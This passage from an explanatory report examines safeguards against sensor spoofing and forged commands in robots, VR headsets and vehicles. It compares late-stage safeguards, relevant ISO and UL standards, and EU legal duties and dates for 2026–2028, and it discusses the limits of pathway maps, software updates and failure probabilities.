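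A safeguard late in the pathway, such as a limit on motor speed, works whatever caused the error, so the designer doesn't have to predict every attack. It can also be simple enough to test thoroughly, which is rarely possible for a large neural network. It may still prevent the injury if every earlier safeguard fails.

The main objection is that many late safeguards rely on the same description of the world as the software they supervise. Liu and colleagues point out that a plan checker can work perfectly and still approve a dangerous plan if the state it checks is false. In the separation example, the stop function correctly stopped the robot when the measured distance reached the required 1.25 metres, but that measurement was false.

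An analyst can find this weakness by taking each entry point in turn and crossing out every safeguard that depends on the corrupted data. For the warehouse robot, the result might look like this:

| Safeguard | LiDAR misses a person | Intruder forges a velocity command | Stored map omits a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | No help | Works if the intruder has no keys | No help |
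| Stop function using the same LiDAR | No help | Works if every command passes through it | Works |
| Stop function using a separate depth camera | Works if the camera detects the person | Works if every command passes through it | Works if the camera detects the shelf |
| Speed limit in the motor drive | Makes the impact weaker | Makes the impact weaker | Makes the impact weaker |
| Bumper that cuts power on contact | Works after contact | Works after contact | Works after contact |

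The first column has the fewest safeguards that can prevent contact, although a robot with the first two might look well protected on a list of features. The bumper doesn't depend on the LiDAR, the network or the map, but it acts only after the robot has touched someone, so the robot also needs the speed limit to keep that contact gentle.

A late stop also has to leave the machine in a safe condition. A wheeled robot can usually stand still, but a drone in flight can't, and a humanoid that loses power mid-stride may fall on someone. Relying only on late safeguards can cause more false stops, which make the machine less useful and may tempt staff to override the safeguards.

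It is probably best to keep the late stop and protect the data it uses. Liu and colleagues suggest running fast geometric checks in every control cycle and adding slower checks by a foundation model when something looks abnormal. They warn that a supervising model is not very independent if it belongs to the same family as the planner or reads the same corrupted state. Sensor fusion needs the same scrutiny, because a second sensor helps only if the system gives it enough weight when the first is wrong.

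### What the standards require

No major standard requires a graph like SEPG, but several require parts of the analysis behind one.

| Standard | Subject | Required analysis | Gap for sensor spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | Possible damage, threats and attack paths, with ratings for feasibility and impact | No set way to record how long an error lasts |
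| ISO 21448 | Road vehicle functions that can be hazardous without a fault | Conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, including a search for unknown ones | Excludes deliberate attacks |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, such as self-driving cars | A full safety case, independent assessment and indicators to track in use | Leaves the choice of method to the developer |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control systems | Division into zones and the connections between them, with a security target for each | False light or sound doesn't arrive through a network connection |
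| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | A general risk assessment and a cyber threat assessment | Depends on whether the analyst counts spoofing as a cyber threat |

ISO/SAE 21434 is the standard that comes closest to a pathway map. It requires the analyst to connect a possible injury to a threat and then to the steps an attacker must take. It also requires a cybersecurity case, which is an assurance case for security. ISO 21448 covers much of the same analysis for accidental causes such as glare. A carmaker that assigns the two standards to separate teams may get two analyses of the same camera error and no agreement on the shared safeguard.

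UL 4600 puts the most emphasis on what happens after deployment. Its safety performance indicators are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the headset, one might be how often wearers cross the boundary before the warning appears. The manufacturer couldn't reliably measure this from the headset's own position estimate, so it would need user reports or a separate measurement.

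Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compare the 2011 and 2025 versions of ISO 10218 in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The 2011 version did not cover cybersecurity, but the 2025 version requires a cyber threat assessment. If the assessment finds that a threat could create a safety risk, the manufacturer must add measures such as user authentication and encrypted communication. If the analyst's pathway map doesn't connect a forged message to a dangerous movement, the assessment may not require the authentication that would have blocked the message.

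The new version also requires countermeasures against corrupted, delayed or disguised messages in safety functions. Companies that install robots must consider 22 kinds of task in their risk assessments, up from 10, including software integration and changes to the application. Both parts of the standard refer to ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery risk assessment, for the method.

Many of the machines in the published attacks fall outside ISO 10218, which excludes consumer products, medical robots and service robots that deal with the public. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218 also excludes mobility, so it wouldn't cover how the warehouse robot drives. A separate standard, ISO 3691-4, covers driverless industrial trucks.

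### Duties and dates in European law

Following a standard is usually voluntary, but manufacturers that sell in the European Union also have legal duties. Several of these duties are changing between 2026 and 2028.

| Law | What it covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer products, where no more specific EU rule covers the risk | Since 13 December 2024 |
| Radio Equipment Directive, cybersecurity rules | Many internet-connected wireless products | Since 1 August 2025 |
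| Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected hardware and software | Reporting since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Machinery, including most robots on the ground | From 20 January 2027 |

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard, where the risks make this appropriate. It also requires protection against accidental or deliberate corruption of safety-critical software and data. A manufacturer could use a pathway map to show which attempts it considered and how the machine withstands them. Published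 research on a particular kind of sensor spoofing makes it harder to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744) amended the rules for AI in machinery. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Lawmakers were concerned that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would overlap. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that they moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's annex for products that mainly follow their own sector's law. The technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will therefore go into the Machinery Regulation.

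Those requirements don't exist yet. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add them through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), sector laws will "in due course" include requirements matching Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover risk management, record-keeping, robustness and cybersecurity. The text also delays the AI Act's own high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

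Ståhl and Romani regard the wait as a two-year limbo for workers, because voluntary standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing before lawmakers adopted the amendment, emphasized that manufacturers must still assess risks using current technical standards and, to avoid liability, take account of the latest scientific knowledge. A robot maker therefore can't ignore AI failures in 2027, but a safety representative will have fewer specific requirements to hold it to.

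The Cyber Resilience Act covers both connected robots and headsets. Since 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026), manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A laboratory demonstration doesn't by itself count as active exploitation, so this duty wouldn't have required the headset manufacturers to report Jiang and colleagues' findings. Under the text adopted in 2024, the wider duties begin on 11 December 2027. They include a cybersecurity risk assessment, a process for handling reported vulnerabilities, and security updates.

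It is less certain whether the Act covers a sensor whose readings can be altered by sound. The Act's requirements mostly concern unauthorized access, data integrity, and updates, and they don't mention sensor spoofing. A manufacturer could argue that the sensor's physical response to sound isn't a software weakness, but a regulator could reply that the product let an outsider falsify data its safety function depends on.

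For consumer headsets, the General Product Safety Regulation fits the boundary problem more closely. It requires manufacturers to analyse a product's risks before selling it. One factor in judging safety is whether the product has suitable cybersecurity features to protect it from outside influences, including malicious people, that could affect safety. A headset is also radio equipment, but the Radio Equipment Directive's cybersecurity rules cover networks, personal data and payment fraud, not physical collisions. An injured wearer may be able to claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive if the manufacturer put the headset on sale after 9 December 2026.

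Cars fall outside both the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act. UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU applies to new vehicles, requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system, and many of them use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they do.

### Missing paths, software updates and missing probabilities

A pathway map doesn't show what its author left out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that building SEPGs by hand can be error-prone and depends on the analyst's expertise. They designed the method for "systematization rather than formal verification", so a finished graph doesn't prove that no other path exists. An assurance case that presents the graph as such proof is weaker than one with no map, because readers may stop looking for other causes.

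The problem is smaller if one analyst starts from the sensors and follows errors forwards while another starts from dangerous commands and works back. Any path that only one of them finds shows where the other's method is weak. Records from use can also give a rough measure of what the map is missing. Suppose a fleet logs 40 near misses, and 6 of them have a cause that appears only once in the log. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next near miss will have a new cause at about 6/40, or 15%, which would be a poor basis for claiming that the map is complete. The estimate assumes that near misses occur at random, so it can't predict what a deliberate attacker will try.

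Updates are a more routine problem. A map describes one version of the software, and an update can remove a safeguard without changing any sensor. For example, the Quest's automatic stationary boundary no longer shows a grid as the wearer approaches the edge. In the headset case, this breaks the third link even if tracking is perfect, so the claim could become false while all the evidence for the other links remained valid.

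The remedy is to label every piece of evidence with the software version it came from. After an update, the developer repeats the tests for the links that changed and for every later link that uses their output. This takes less work than repeating every test, but it works only if the map shows all the connections. Retraining a vision-language-action model may change everything between the camera and the motors, so the developer has to repeat almost all the tests. The amended AI Act treats major changes similarly. A manufacturer can keep selling an existing model of high-risk AI system under the old rules, but loses that exemption if it significantly changes the design after the deadline.

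The lack of probabilities in pathway maps is the hardest objection to answer, because most safety decisions depend on how likely an accident is. Functional safety standards do provide some failure rates. ISO 10218 requires the safety functions of larger or faster robots to meet performance level d, which corresponds to one dangerous failure per 1 million to 10 million hours. But that range covers failures of the safety equipment, such as a worn relay. A laser scanner can meet the requirement and still report a false distance under interference, even when every component is working correctly.

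In an assurance case, an analyst can treat random faults and attacks separately. The analyst can compare the rate of random faults with a limit. For attacks, the analyst can state the chance that an attempt causes harm, measured in tests with the worst interference that is realistic for the site. Specifying that interference also lets the buyer see what the manufacturer has not tested.

Such tests need far more runs than most published experiments contain. The boundary experiment had 15 runs, which is enough to show that the headset does not always warn in time. But if a manufacturer added a safeguard and it worked in all of 15 new runs, the safeguard's true failure rate under the same interference could still be as high as 18%.
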